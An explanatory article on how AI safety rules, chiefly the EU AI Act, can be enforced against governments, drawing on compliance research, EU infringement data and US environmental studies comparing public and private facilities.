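# Enforcing AI safety obligations on governments

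## What it means to enforce AI safety rules against a government

Enforcing AI safety obligations on governments means making public authorities obey the AI rules that apply to them. Such a rule may require a government to set up a supervisor for AI companies, to test a system before its police use it, or to keep its own laboratories from training a model that nobody can control. The enforcer is outside the government in question, or at least outside the offending part of it. It may be the European Commission, a federal justice department or the other parties to a treaty. Most AI law regulates companies. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024 and applies in stages, does so too, but it also places duties on the Union's 27 member states and their public bodies.

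Whether a government obeys AI safety rules is a narrower question than whether AI in its country is safe. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) distinguishes compliance (conduct matches the rule) from implementation (the state adopts domestic rules that should bring compliance about) and effectiveness (the problem shrinks). A government can pass an AI statute and never apply it. It can also comply fully and achieve nothing because the rule requires too little, which enforcement cannot fix. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

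### Regulator, user, developer

A government can fail to meet its AI safety obligations when it regulates others, when it uses AI, or when it develops, funds or hosts AI projects.

A government's failure as a regulator is the easiest to see. Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to name the national authorities that will supervise the law. A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reported that not all states had formally named theirs. *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Ireland was among the few states ready that September, with about 15 authorities. By 17 June 2026, the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine states with both kinds of authority the Act requires, one to check AI systems on the market and one to oversee the bodies that certify them.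 Another twelve had partly met the requirement, and six had named no authorities.

Denmark is an example of how such a gap affects citizens. The Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, require that users can tell when they are talking to a chatbot and that deepfakes are labelled. According to the Danish newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026), the government had still not decided who would supervise these rules. A bill on supervision had lapsed with the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, criticised the lack of any real way for citizens to complain when they find an unlabelled deepfake. A state can also name an authority but give it no staff or powers, and a count of named authorities will miss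 this.

A police force, welfare office or army that runs an AI system under its own authority is a user, which the AI Act calls a deployer. Police forces already use AI to identify exploited children and support emergency call centres, according to a European Parliament briefing summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Act classes certain law-enforcement systems as high-risk. In an early case of such use going wrong, the Dutch SyRI system linked data from many public databases to flag people as likely benefit cheats, until the District Court of The Hague ruled in 2020 that the law behind it breached the right to private life.

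Some governments fund AI developers. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon family of language models, so a duty to test models before release would fall there on the state's own researchers. Governments also have obligations as hosts of AI development. A government that promises others to limit large training runs has to apply that limit to every data centre on its territory, including private ones.

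### Union, federation, treaty

How hard an enforcer can press a government depends on the legal setting. The European Union is a supranational union whose law ranks above national law, takes effect without ratification and is backed by an independent court (Börzel, *Why Noncompliance*, 2021). In September 2026, the European Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step in a case, to nearly all member states for missing deadlines to put directives into national law, and gave them two months to reply (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). Even so, a government may reject the rule itself. Börzel observes that states usually argue that a law does not cover the case in hand, but that Greece, Italy, Hungary and Poland denied that the EU had any authority over the matter during the crises over the euro, migration and the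 rule of law.

In a federation such as the United States or Germany, one constitution binds both the federal and state governments. The federal government can take a state to court, and it often controls funding that the state wants. But there is no authority above the federal government. When its army or intelligence service breaks a rule, another part of the same government has to enforce it.

Sovereign states that sign a treaty have no authority above them, and generally no court can summon them without their consent. A treaty on AI is still mostly a plan. Uuk reported in October 2026 that Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hurt innovation.

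### Why a state is a different target from a company

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect AI companies' models, restrict their access to the market and fine the companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. None of these powers would work the same way against a government.

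A fine on a company comes out of its owners' profits, but a fine on a state comes out of the treasury, so taxpayers bear it, including the people the broken rule should have protected. The responsible minister loses nothing directly and may have left office before the fine is due. The fine can still hurt the government by embarrassing it or straining its budget, but that pressure is political and depends on people in the country caring about it.

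A state also holds no licence that anyone could revoke. Oil tankers show how effective that kind of threat can be. For more than two decades after 1954, treaty limits on dumping oil at sea had little success. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, draw on research by Ronald Mitchell to describe what changed. A new agreement, MARPOL, required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine, and compliance became almost perfect. This remedy worked on commercial ships in foreign ports. MARPOL exempts warships and other state ships on non-commercial service, and outsiders have no comparable way to stop a police force from operating.

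A government that breaks AI safety rules may also control the body that enforces them. A national AI authority gets its budget, staff and legal powers from the government whose police it has to inspect. An episode from arms control shows how this can go wrong even when nobody cheats. The Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted that tests stay within the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so the Defense Department set up its own legal unit to review each test. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the US government would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

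A government can also change the law or leave a treaty. The missile treaty and the 1963 test ban both had withdrawal clauses, and the United States used the missile treaty's in 2002. A state that uses such a clause breaks no obligation, though it may weaken the regime. Governments more commonly delay compliance. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business federation Dansk Industri told the Danish press that companies cannot choose to put off their own compliance until the coming parliamentary year.

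### Why governments break rules

How an enforcer should respond depends on why governments disobey. Scholars of international law have disagreed about the reasons since the early 1990s, mostly when considering trade, arms and pollution.

On the enforcement view, a state breaks a rule because it gains by doing so. States mostly keep their treaties even though most treaties have weak penalties or none, which seems to count against this view. Downs and colleagues reply that states choose which treaties to sign and rarely sign ones they expect to break. They compare this to a school orchestra that plays few wrong notes after its rehearsals are cut by 75%. A board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. A high compliance rate therefore means little unless we know the treaty's depth, which is how far it moves states from what they would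 have done without it.

A model of tariff cuts between two states makes the link between depth and punishment exact. Write C for a state's payoff in a period when both comply, D for its payoff when it alone cheats, and N for its payoff once cooperation has collapsed. Let δ, a number below 1, be the weight a state gives to next period's payoff relative to this one's. A punishment lasting T periods deters cheating if

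D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (C − N).

The left side is the one-time gain from cheating, and the right side is the cooperation the cheater gives up. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95 and start from tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% then needs a punishment of only two periods. Even a permanent punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than 37.19%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of complying. The condition doesn't consider fairness, only whether the offender loses at least as much from the penalty as it gained by cheating, whatever harm it did to others.

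Applied to AI, this argument predicts that governments will keep easy duties, such as labelling a public chatbot, with hardly any pressure, but will break a duty that deprives an intelligence service of a valuable tool unless the penalty is large. It also predicts that they will not agree to large penalties. Leaders know they may want to break the rules one day, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to accept when domestic pressure demands a breach. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if real temptations to cheat are rare in regulation.

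Chayes and Chayes, who represent the management view, think willful violations are rare. They admit that nobody can prove that states generally tend to comply, but they use this as a working assumption because it directs attention to problems that can be fixed. They give three practical reasons for it. Officials do not have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so bureaucracies follow rules by default. States negotiate treaties at length and shape them to their interests before signing. Officials, like other people, also feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent violations to vague wording, lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes.

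Any state, however poor, can obey a ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A treaty that cuts sulphur emissions is harder to obey, because the state has to build a domestic system of laws and regulations to change what private firms do. Supervising AI companies is more like cutting emissions, and a government may fail at it despite trying in good faith. A ban on some police uses of AI is closer to the test ban, and few people would believe a government that said it was unable to comply. The management view predicts that breaches will cluster where administration is weak or the duty is unclear, and that guidance, money and negotiation will reduce them. On this view, sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

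Neither view fully explains the missing AI authorities. Denmark's lapsed bill looks like an administrative accident, but Denmark has capable officials, and Börzel places it among the EU's best compliers. Ten months after the deadline, 18 states had still not fully named their authorities, which also looks like what happens when there is no penalty for being late.

Simmons (2009) argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that governments comply with human rights treaties mainly because of pressure from inside the country. She agrees with the sceptics that other states seldom punish abuses. They have little to gain from it and something to lose, and they go easy on important partners. In 2000, countries whose preferential trade agreements had human rights clauses had an average GDP of about $102 billion, against $469 billion for those without. Threats to respond in kind do not work either, since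 no government will mistreat its own citizens because another has done so. But a treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give courts a text to apply, and give groups a reason to organise. How much they organise depends on how highly they value the right and how likely they are to win it. Simmons therefore expects the largest gains in countries that are neither stable autocracies, where protest is hopeless, nor stable democracies, where people mostly have the right already, though she thinks some governments will never change much.

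For AI, the domestic view predicts that a rule will constrain a government when someone has a claim under it, knows about the claim and can go to court. A person whose benefit claim a computer has wrongly flagged resembles the people Simmons studied, provided that person learns of the system. A pledge between rival powers not to build a dangerous model has no such claimant, but each side can respond to a breach by building one too. The enforcement view is therefore probably more useful for understanding the pledge, and the domestic view for understanding the benefits case.

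In *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments*, Börzel, Hofmann and Panke (2009) draw two opposite predictions about EU cases from the enforcement view. A powerful state may hold out through successive stages of a case, or it may deter the Commission from pursuing the case at all. From the management view, they predict that cases will go further against states with inefficient bureaucracies or with many political actors able to block a decision. They treat legitimacy as a separate cause and expect governments to settle sooner where the public supports the rule of law and the EU.

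Anyone who wants to hold governments to AI rules has to begin with the statistical record of which governments break rules, and why. The next step is to draft duties that can be checked, because otherwise nobody can enforce them. An enforcer can then open a case, decide whether to pursue it, and use fines or withhold money. National courts, regulators and auditors can do part of the work from within the state. The last and hardest cases are security agencies that work in secret, federal governments that have to police themselves, and treaties between states that do not trust each other.

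## Which governments break rules, and why

AI rules for public bodies are too new to have produced compliance statistics, so the evidence on which governments break rules comes from older law. Researchers in the United States have compared public and private facilities that must obey the same pollution and drinking-water statutes. In Europe, political scientists have counted the cases that the European Commission has brought against member states since 1978. The American comparisons are most relevant to governments as users of AI, because a public hospital that has to follow rules on diagnostic software is in much the same position as one with an air-pollution permit. The European counts are closer to the situation of states as regulators, which have to pass laws and set up authorities.

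### Public bodies and private firms under the same law

Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, trace the question to a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal called *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* Wilson and Rachal doubted that it could, because a public agency has friends in the legislature, the courts and interest groups. When a regulator presses the agency, it or its friends can easily seek an exemption and have a good chance of getting one. They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and that people who want more regulation may have to let private firms run services. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that the US government owns, behaved much as they expected. It resisted two environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam, lost a series of administrative disputes and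 court cases, and then won an exemption for the dam from Congress.

For nearly forty years almost all research on the question consisted of case studies like that one. Konisky and Teodoro turned the idea into a theory they could test on thousands of facilities. A regulated body complies when it expects to lose less by complying than by violating. A public and a private hospital pay the same for a cleaner boiler, but the public manager has to win political support for the money, while the private one can raise prices to cover it. A public body also loses less by violating, because regulators punish it less often, it has no market share or share price to lose, and it wins more of its appeals to politicians and courts. A given violation does the same damage whoever commits it, but punishing a public body is harder when the regulator depends on its services, sees its managers as fellow public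 servants, or expects someone to overturn the penalty.

Jerch (2026), in *Municipal Governments Under the Clean Water Act*, found that American local governments paid for the treatment works that the 1972 act required by tripling the fees they charged residents. So public bodies can pass on the cost of compliance, though they need a political decision to do it.

Konisky and Teodoro tested their argument on two laws administered by the US Environmental Protection Agency. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants and about 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied the 4,277 water utilities that served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of them. The regressions controlled for state, year, facility size, the facility's record in the previous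 year, and the surrounding county's poverty, income, unemployment and racial makeup. The air regressions also controlled for earlier inspections, and the water regressions for water source and system age.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance, Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violator, Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
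| Health violations, Safe Drinking Water Act | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations, Safe Drinking Water Act | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

These percentages are relative, and the absolute differences are small. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air comparison to every kind of large facility, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The drinking-water result is better supported, since *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020) also reports significantly more contaminant and treatment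 violations at publicly owned systems.

The evidence that regulators go easy on public bodies is weaker than the evidence that public bodies break the rules more often. Of the three gaps in penalties, only the gap in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gaps are real for the population they studied because their data cover nearly every facility. But they also use significance to judge how confidently they can separate a pattern from random processes, and by that standard the other two gaps could be due to chance.

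The largest gap in the table is in monitoring violations, which are failures to take water samples, analyse them properly or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro think these are the better test of management, because a utility can break a health limit through no fault of its own if the river is polluted upstream. Most duties on a public body that uses AI are also procedural, such as testing the system, keeping records, assigning someone to watch it and reporting what goes wrong.

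In *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Dietrich Earnhart of the University of Kansas and Sarah Jacobson of Williams College reached a more hopeful result under a third law, the Clean Water Act, which limits what facilities may discharge. They used monthly records from September 1997 to January 2016 for major facilities in six states, of which 728 were private, 1,346 were municipal wastewater plants and 441 were other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants. After an enforcement action, public facilities committed measurably fewer violations, but enforcement had no significant effect on private ones.

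Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that non-financial and institutional pressures may influence public managers more than money does. A plant manager who answers to a mayor, for instance, may fear a formal finding even if the fine is trivial. This weakens the claim that penalties are useless against public bodies, though regulators may still impose too few of them.

Earnhart and Jacobson's results on violations differ in part from Konisky and Teodoro's. Municipal plants exceeded their discharge limits more often than private facilities but were much more diligent about reporting their violations, whereas Konisky and Teodoro found public water utilities worse at reporting. The 441 other public facilities exceeded their limits less often than private ones, though Konisky and Teodoro had found that public hospitals and power plants did worse under the air law. Earnhart and Jacobson infer that forces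 outside the managers' control cause many of the municipal violations. Regulators took action against municipal plants more often than against private facilities, but plants that violate more often will draw more action even from a regulator that treats both groups the same. Because the two studies cover different laws, years and samples, the safest reading is that the kind of public body matters at least as much as public ownership.

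In a short brief on their findings in *Environmental Regulation*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) list possible remedies: subsidies for compliance, stronger leadership inside public agencies, different incentives for regulators, and privatisation. Privatisation is not an option where the stakes are highest, because no government will privatise its police to make them obey an AI law. The American studies also mostly cover higher governments regulating lower ones, since 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities were local and only 73 were federal. They therefore offer little evidence about a national government that has to restrain its own ministries.

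### Member states under EU law

Börzel has the largest dataset on whole states. By March 2000 she had spent two years coding cases by hand from the Commission's annual reports, whose totals did not match the cases listed in their annexes. A Commission official worried that her figures would damage the credibility of the published ones, and the Commission offered her the case records from its internal database for 1978 to 1999 if she set her own data aside. She has since extended the data to 2017.

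The Berlin Infringement Database holds 13,367 cases. In each, the Commission sent at least a reasoned opinion, its final written warning before it can take a state to court. Börzel starts at that stage because the Commission keeps most earlier letters confidential and the disputes that states settle quickly are over by then.

A raw count of cases is misleading over time, because the EU has gained both laws and members. Börzel divides the count by what she calls violative opportunities:

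rate = reasoned opinions in a year ÷ (EU laws in force × member states)

In 1978 nine states had to comply with about 4,000 laws, which gave them some 36,000 opportunities to break one. By 2012, 27 states had to comply with nearly 12,000 laws, which gave them about 324,000. The European Commission could therefore have sent nine times as many warnings without any state behaving worse. Adjusted for the number of opportunities, the rate was about 2 reasoned opinions per thousand in 1978, peaked at 5.5 in 1994, and was below 1 by 2012. (The book's text gives these figures "per ten", but its formula yields rates per thousand.) Some of that fall may reflect which cases the Commission chose to pursue.

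The denominator is rough. Börzel calculated from the EU's public legal database that 34,949 regulations were in force in 2012, while the Commission's annual report gave 9,576. For the denominator, she used figures from the EU's publications office. The formula also assumes that every state can break every law, although landlocked Austria cannot break the rules on deep-sea fishing. She assumes that such differences even out.

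States have infringed more than 60% of directives at least once, but less than 2% of regulations. A directive tells states what to achieve and leaves them to write it into national law, a step called transposition, while a regulation applies directly. Late or incomplete transposition accounts for more than half of all the cases in the database. Although the AI Act is a regulation, states need national legislation to name, empower and fund their AI authorities, just as they would for a directive, and many were late in passing it.

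Compliance also varies by policy field. Relative to the number of directives in each field, justice and home affairs, which includes asylum and borders, has the worst record, followed by environment and then information society and media. Rules on government use of AI fall partly under justice and home affairs and partly under information society and media. Börzel argues that states resist rules that protect people from harm more than rules that open markets, because protective rules cost more to implement and those costs are more likely to cause a political fight.

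Italy, Greece, Portugal, Belgium and France account for about half of all cases. Denmark has the fewest. Apart from Poland, the countries that joined from 2004 onwards do better than most older members. Wealth does not explain the pattern, since France and Italy are richer than Greece and Portugal. Enthusiasm for the EU does not explain it either, since Italy has long been pro-European, while Denmark and Britain (a member until 2020) have not.

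Börzel explains why some EU states break EU law more than others by their power, their capacity and politicisation, meaning how far the cost of a law becomes a matter of political conflict at home. She tested these factors on the 15 older members from 1979 to 2012 with a count regression. She measured power by how often a state's votes could tip a majority in the Council, where national ministers adopt EU law. Each extra point on this scale goes with about 7% more reasoned opinions (coefficient 0.072). An extra point of bureaucratic quality goes with about 4% fewer, and an extra point of public opposition to the EU with about 2% fewer. Income per head has no significant effect once the model includes bureaucratic quality. A state's wealth matters less than whether its officials can bring together the money, staff and expertise it already has.

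Börzel argues that powerful states break more rules because they can hold out through a case against them. Italy, France and Germany often let cases reach the Court of Justice, while Denmark and Portugal tend to give in early. She argues that if big states were mainly deterring the Commission from bringing cases, they would face fewer than small states do. This is a fair inference about which effect is stronger, but the Commission may still spare big states some of the cases it could have brought.

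More surprisingly, governments break EU rules less often when their publics oppose the EU, although one would expect people who dislike the EU to elect governments that disobey it. Börzel thinks this is because a government with a hostile public can credibly say, while a law is being negotiated, that it cannot accept a demanding rule, and so it gets a less demanding one.

The directive on environmental impact assessment is her clearest example. Britain already assessed large projects voluntarily, yet it fought the proposal through more than forty working-group meetings and cut the list of projects that needed an assessment. Germany, whose laws conflicted with the directive much more sharply, won no concessions that would have reduced the changes it had to make. Its parliament transposed the directive incompletely and more than two years late, the Commission took the case to court twice, and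 Germany finally changed its law in 2001, fourteen years after the directive took effect. Britain's good record on this directive is therefore partly due to its success in weakening it. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties that require little. For AI, this suggests that a government that objects loudly during drafting may later comply well because it has weakened the rule for everyone.

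Power and capacity alone do not explain every state's compliance. Germany, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg all comply worse than their votes and bureaucracies would suggest. Börzel explains each case separately, citing Germany's pro-European public and strong domestic veto players, Belgium's fragile coalitions, and Luxembourg's failure to use the resources it has. Austria fits the theory poorly, since its public is nearly as hostile to the EU as Britain's was and its record is mediocre. These explanations were fitted after the fact to five cases out of fifteen, so they deserve less weight than the regression. Surprisingly, strong regional governments are associated with fewer violations in the regression, although they are usually thought to get in the way. States that trade more within the EU also have more cases, although they gain most from its rules.

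### Why case counts are not violations

Every figure in the European research is a count of prosecutions. Börzel (2001), in *Non-Compliance in the European Union*, warned that such a count cannot measure the amount of law-breaking. It can support comparisons between states, years or policy fields only if the cases the Commission pursues resemble a random sample of all breaches. Each stage between a breach and a published statistic gives reason to doubt that they do.

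Some breaches are easier to detect than others. If a state does not tell the Commission how it has transposed a directive, the Commission automatically opens a case. In the 2001 paper, these cases made up more than two-thirds of all cases opened. When a state has the right law but ignores it, the Commission has to rely on the state's own reports, on consultants and on complaints. Its officials can visit, but visits take time and a state can block them.

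Some countries produce far more complaints relative to their population than others. Between 1983 and 1999, Germany had 22% of the EU's population and produced 12% of the complaints, while Greece had 3% of the population and produced over 10%. Börzel found no single factor that explained the differences. With AI, the differences could have a simpler cause. Few complaints will reach anyone in a country where people have no office to complain to, as with Denmark's transparency rules in August 2026.

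Better detection can make a government look worse while it is improving. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* examines a programme that made American facilities report their wastewater discharges online and checked the reports automatically. Reports became more complete and discharges fell, yet the number of reported violations rose. The effects were larger at publicly owned facilities. A country that builds a good register of police AI systems should expect a similar rise in recorded violations in the register's first years, and an enforcer that ranks countries by recorded violations would punish it for keeping records.

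The Commission's reporting has distorted the figures too. For 1978 to 1999, its annual reports counted 5,762 reasoned opinions but listed only 4,241 individually, because the lists left out any case closed by the end of the year. The lists therefore missed cases in which governments complied quickly. When one department changed its name and remit, recorded complaints in its field fell from 382 in 1992 to 34 in 1993. Börzel's later database includes the cases missing from the lists because it draws on the Commission's own files, but it cannot include breaches the Commission never learned of.

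Selection by the prosecutor is harder to correct. The Commission has too few staff to pursue every breach and has said that it concentrates on serious infringements and on late or wrong transposition. Fjelstul (2019), in *Papers on the Political Economy of the European Union*, uses a formal model to study which cases such a prosecutor does not bring. In the model, a government chooses how closely to apply a law, the Commission decides whether to sue, and the Court decides the case. The Court does not want to issue rulings that states ignore, so it is less likely to rule against a state that would find it very difficult to obey. The Commission foresees this and does not sue, so the breach never enters the statistics.

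Fjelstul's model also predicts that a government expecting a lawsuit will comply more in advance, and that this effect is largest when its preferences differ moderately from the law. When they barely differ there is little to correct, and when they differ greatly the threat is empty. Fjelstul tested this on more than 14,000 instances between 2004 and 2015 in which a state had to implement a directive harmonising industry rules, recording whether the Commission brought a case each time. The results fitted the model better than an alternative in which the Court does not care whether states obey it.

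Fjelstul's result is in some tension with Börzel's view that the infringement data contain no systematic bias, but the two are compatible. In 2007 Börzel surveyed the legal experts at the EU offices of the 15 older member states, and 14 replied. More than two-thirds saw no bias towards particular states, and the states they named as best and worst matched the Commission's figures. This is only partly reassuring, because the experts may well have formed their impressions from those figures. Even if the Commission treats France and Finland alike, it could still avoid, in both, the breaches it has least hope of ending. For AI, that would mean a record full of missing authorities and late paperwork, with few cases about systems that police and border forces badly want to keep.

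The outcome of a case is also ambiguous, because a case that closes early looks the same in the record whether the state complied or the Commission gave up. Of Börzel's 13,367 cases, the Commission referred about 30% to the Court and withdrew 1,635 of those before judgment. The Court decided 2,304 and ruled against the state in 92% of them. Fewer than a hundred went to the Court a second time. These numbers could mean that governments give in under pressure, or that the Commission drops its weak cases.

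In *The Politics of International Oversight* (2018), Joshua Fjelstul and Clifford Carrubba examined whether states that settle had broken the law by accident or on purpose. A government that made a mistake has little to gain by holding out once the European Commission points it out, but one that meant to break the rule will give way only if it expects the Commission to go to court and win. Fjelstul and Carrubba built a formal model of the bargaining before trial and tested it on more than 13,000 infringement cases from 2003 to 2013. They concluded that both kinds of breach occur and that intentional ones are more common. In their account, the Commission often corrects deliberate breaches but drops cases it thinks it will lose.

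This finding is evidence against Chayes and Chayes's view that governments rarely break rules on purpose. However, it is inferred from how cases ended, because the files don't record governments' intentions. It also comes from a system with a permanent prosecutor and a court that can order fines, so it may not hold for an AI treaty that has neither.

### Governments that cannot, will not or hide

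Knowing why a government breached a duty helps an enforcer choose its tools. Some governments cannot comply, some refuse to, and some hide what they do. The same government can fall into all three groups, each for a different duty. For example, it may lack the engineers to staff an AI authority, refuse to give up face recognition at its borders, and not disclose which AI systems its intelligence service uses.

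A government that cannot comply lacks people, money or, most often in Börzel's data, an administration able to coordinate them. It breaks many different laws without disputing them. With AI, such a government is likely to fail at duties that need new institutions and scarce technical skill. It is likely to name its authorities late or leave them without staff who can examine a model, and to be slow to approve and supervise the private bodies that certify high-risk systems. Small public bodies that use AI may also fail to comply. A town that buys software to screen housing applications may have nobody able to test it, much as municipal treatment plants exceed their limits for reasons their managers do not control.

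Tallberg's *Paths to Compliance* associates help with building capacity with the management view, and such help suits governments that break rules because they lack capacity. But governments can also use incapacity as an excuse. Luxembourg has a capable civil service and still transposes directives poorly, and France and Italy break rules despite ample resources. An enforcer can test the excuse by offering staff or money and seeing whether the government accepts. It can also check whether the same ministry manages similarly difficult tasks when it wants to. A police force that has bought and installed a face-recognition system and trained officers to use it can probably write an assessment of it.

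The enforcement view describes governments that are unwilling to comply. Börzel's results suggest that such a government will often be large, have a competent legal service and keep its case going for years. Its breaches tend to be concentrated in a few laws that require it to give up something it values. The AI duties at risk are bans and limits, such as a prohibition on a kind of police surveillance, an order to switch off a welfare-fraud system that saves money, or a cap on training runs at a state-funded laboratory. Any government could comply with these duties, as it could with the nuclear test ban.

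A lower level of government may be the one that breaks the rules. In 2016 several French regions and departments required workers on publicly funded building sites to speak French, which broke EU rules on the free movement of workers. The French government answers to the European Commission for such breaches, whether or not it wanted them. A region or a city police force could similarly adopt a forbidden AI system.

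The third kind of government complies only on paper or conceals its conduct. Infringement data are worst at detecting this, and on the Commission's figures such a government could rank among the best compliers in Europe. Some states notify the Commission early that they have transposed a directive, which keeps the Commission away while the government decides what to do. The studies that Börzel reviews found that the faster the notification, the less complete and correct the law behind it tended to be. In AI law, the duties vulnerable to this kind of evasion are those where an outsider sees only a document. An agency can write an impact assessment after it has bought the system, leave a system off a register, describe a decision as human when an official merely approves the software's output, or run a large model in a classified facility.

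Researchers disagree about how common such concealment is. Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib and Elisabeth Holzleitner argued in 2008 that the newer eastern members lived in a "world of dead letters", passing EU law promptly and then not applying it, which would explain their good record. Börzel doubts that this is general. In a comparison of how states applied 24 directives in four fields, the gap between law and practice was wider in the newer members than in the older ones only in social policy. The 2008 evidence also came from social policy, particularly rules on equal treatment at work, where the post-communist members' enforcement bodies are especially weak. Many national AI authorities are new, and some will be similarly weak.

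## Writing duties that bind public bodies and can be checked

To accuse a government of breaking an AI rule, an enforcer has to show what the rule required and that the government did not comply. How hard that is depends largely on the rule's wording. The EU's AI Act is a useful example because an outsider can quickly check whether governments have met some of its duties but can hardly check others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026.

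The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but it binds police forces, border guards, welfare offices, schools and town halls. In *The AI Act*, the parliamentary adviser Zenner (2024) counted 88 responsibilities that the law gives to member states and their authorities. Of these, 55 are routine work for a regulator, such as receiving incident reports. The duties that constrain governments themselves concern supervision, police face recognition, high-risk systems in public offices, and registration.

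### Naming a supervisor

Article 70 requires each state to name at least one authority of each kind, which most states had not fully done by June 2026. The authorities must act independently and without bias, and have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years, each state must report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and assess whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the report to the European AI Board, where the member states are represented. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish it.

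For AI in policing, border control and the courts, Article 74 limits the state's choice of regulator to the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. This limit matters because many states have given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators, which know how to supervise companies but have little experience of inspecting a police force. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (April 2026) listed nine such countries, including Germany, Ireland and Sweden.

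### Police use of live face recognition

Article 5 bans certain practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, eight of which took effect in February 2025. The most detailed ban covers police use of "real-time remote biometric identification" in public spaces, which usually means cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. Police may use it only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes: searching for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; acting against a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; or looking for a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, if the offence carries at least four years in prison.

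Even then, the police need a national law that permits it, and the full ban remains in any state without one. Where a law exists, a judge or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the request is refused they must stop at once and delete the results. They must also complete a rights impact assessment, register the system, and notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of every use. Those authorities send yearly figures to the Commission, including how many requests judges granted or refused, and the Commission publishes totals. The timeline on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 February 2026 as the date for the first national reports.

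The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Article 26 gives the police up to 48 hours to ask for approval, and they need none when they first identify a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. The boundary between live and recorded is vague, because the Act counts "limited short delays" as live but does not say how long they can be. A police force can therefore move from a near-ban to lighter duties by waiting long enough before it runs a search, and those duties do not apply until December 2027.

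### High-risk systems in public offices

The Act treats AI as high-risk in areas including education, public benefits, policing, migration and justice. Article 26 requires any deployer of such a system, public or private, to follow the supplier's instructions and have trained people with real authority oversee it. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, suspend the system if it appears dangerous, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

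Article 27 also requires public bodies and private providers of public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. They must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form.

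Article 27 does not forbid a body to go ahead when its own assessment is unfavourable. The body can reuse an assessment from a similar case, and since July 2026 it can refer to its data protection assessment for matters already covered there. A regulator can easily check whether an assessment exists, but the article gives it little basis for rejecting a poor one.

A public body can also avoid these duties altogether if the supplier concludes that its system is not high-risk. Article 6 allows this for a listed system that, for example, only prepares material for a human decision, but not for one that profiles people. The supplier must document its reasons and register the system. A welfare office that buys an exempt system does not have to do an impact assessment, so it matters a great deal whether anyone checks the supplier's reasoning.

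### The EU database

Article 49 of the Act requires a public authority to register itself and its use of a high-risk system in an EU database, run by the Commission, before that use begins. The authority may not use a system that its supplier has not registered. The database must be open to the public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Under Annex VIII, the authority must provide a summary of its impact assessment, so citizens can at least read the authority's own conclusions.

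Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and the national authorities supervising those systems can read. Entries in this section are shorter and omit the summary of the impact assessment. AI in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, goes into national registers instead.

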